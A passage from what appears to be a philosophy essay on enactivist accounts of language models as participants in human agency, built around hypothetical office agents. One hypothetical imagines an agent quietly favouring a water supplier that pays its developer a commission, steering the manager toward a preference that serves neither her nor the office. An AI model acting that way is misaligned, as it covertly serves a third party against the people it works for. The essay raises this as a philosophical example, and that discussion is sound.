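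Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, argues that language models become part of human agency. He calls them "linguistic enactors", by which he means that they take part in sense-making by responding in language rather than by moving a body. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) argues that the attitude a model's answer seems to express belongs to the interaction between user and model, not to any inner subject. Cuffari and colleagues, by contrast, deny that such interaction is participatory sense-making, because only the person is autonomous. They argue that the person does extra work to keep the exchange meaningful and may be changed by it, for instance by adopting the model's ways of talking.

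The combined view fits some uses of language models better than others. Cuffari and colleagues distinguish doing something *with* a model, such as writing a report together, from having the model do something *for* somebody, such as managing a calendar. The e-mail to Baker is an example of the first kind. But if the office agent detects at three in the morning that Baker's account number has changed, holds back the payment and writes to him, no one is interacting with it. The manager supplied the general purpose of paying bills correctly, but she is asleep and has no view about this payment. Either the agent intends to hold it back or nobody does, unless the intention belongs to the whole office, much as Hutchins treated a ship's navigation team as a single cognitive system.

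When a person uses a model, the purposes of third parties may also be involved. Noller reports Haraldsen's argument that many digital tools serve the interests of the company that makes them, sometimes against those of the user. If the developer of the office agent earned a commission from one water supplier, and the agent favoured that supplier, the manager could end up with a preference that served neither her nor the office. Parity does not prevent this, because a process can play the right part in her thinking and still have been designed for somebody else's benefit.

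A system that includes the staff does include people who need water. The agent counts the bottles and places the orders, and if it stops, the staff will go without. An enactivist can therefore deny that the agent wants the water to arrive and still accept that the staff and the agent together form a system in which the delivery matters. But it matters because the staff need the water. The agent does the job a stock clerk used to do, without the clerk's own need for water.
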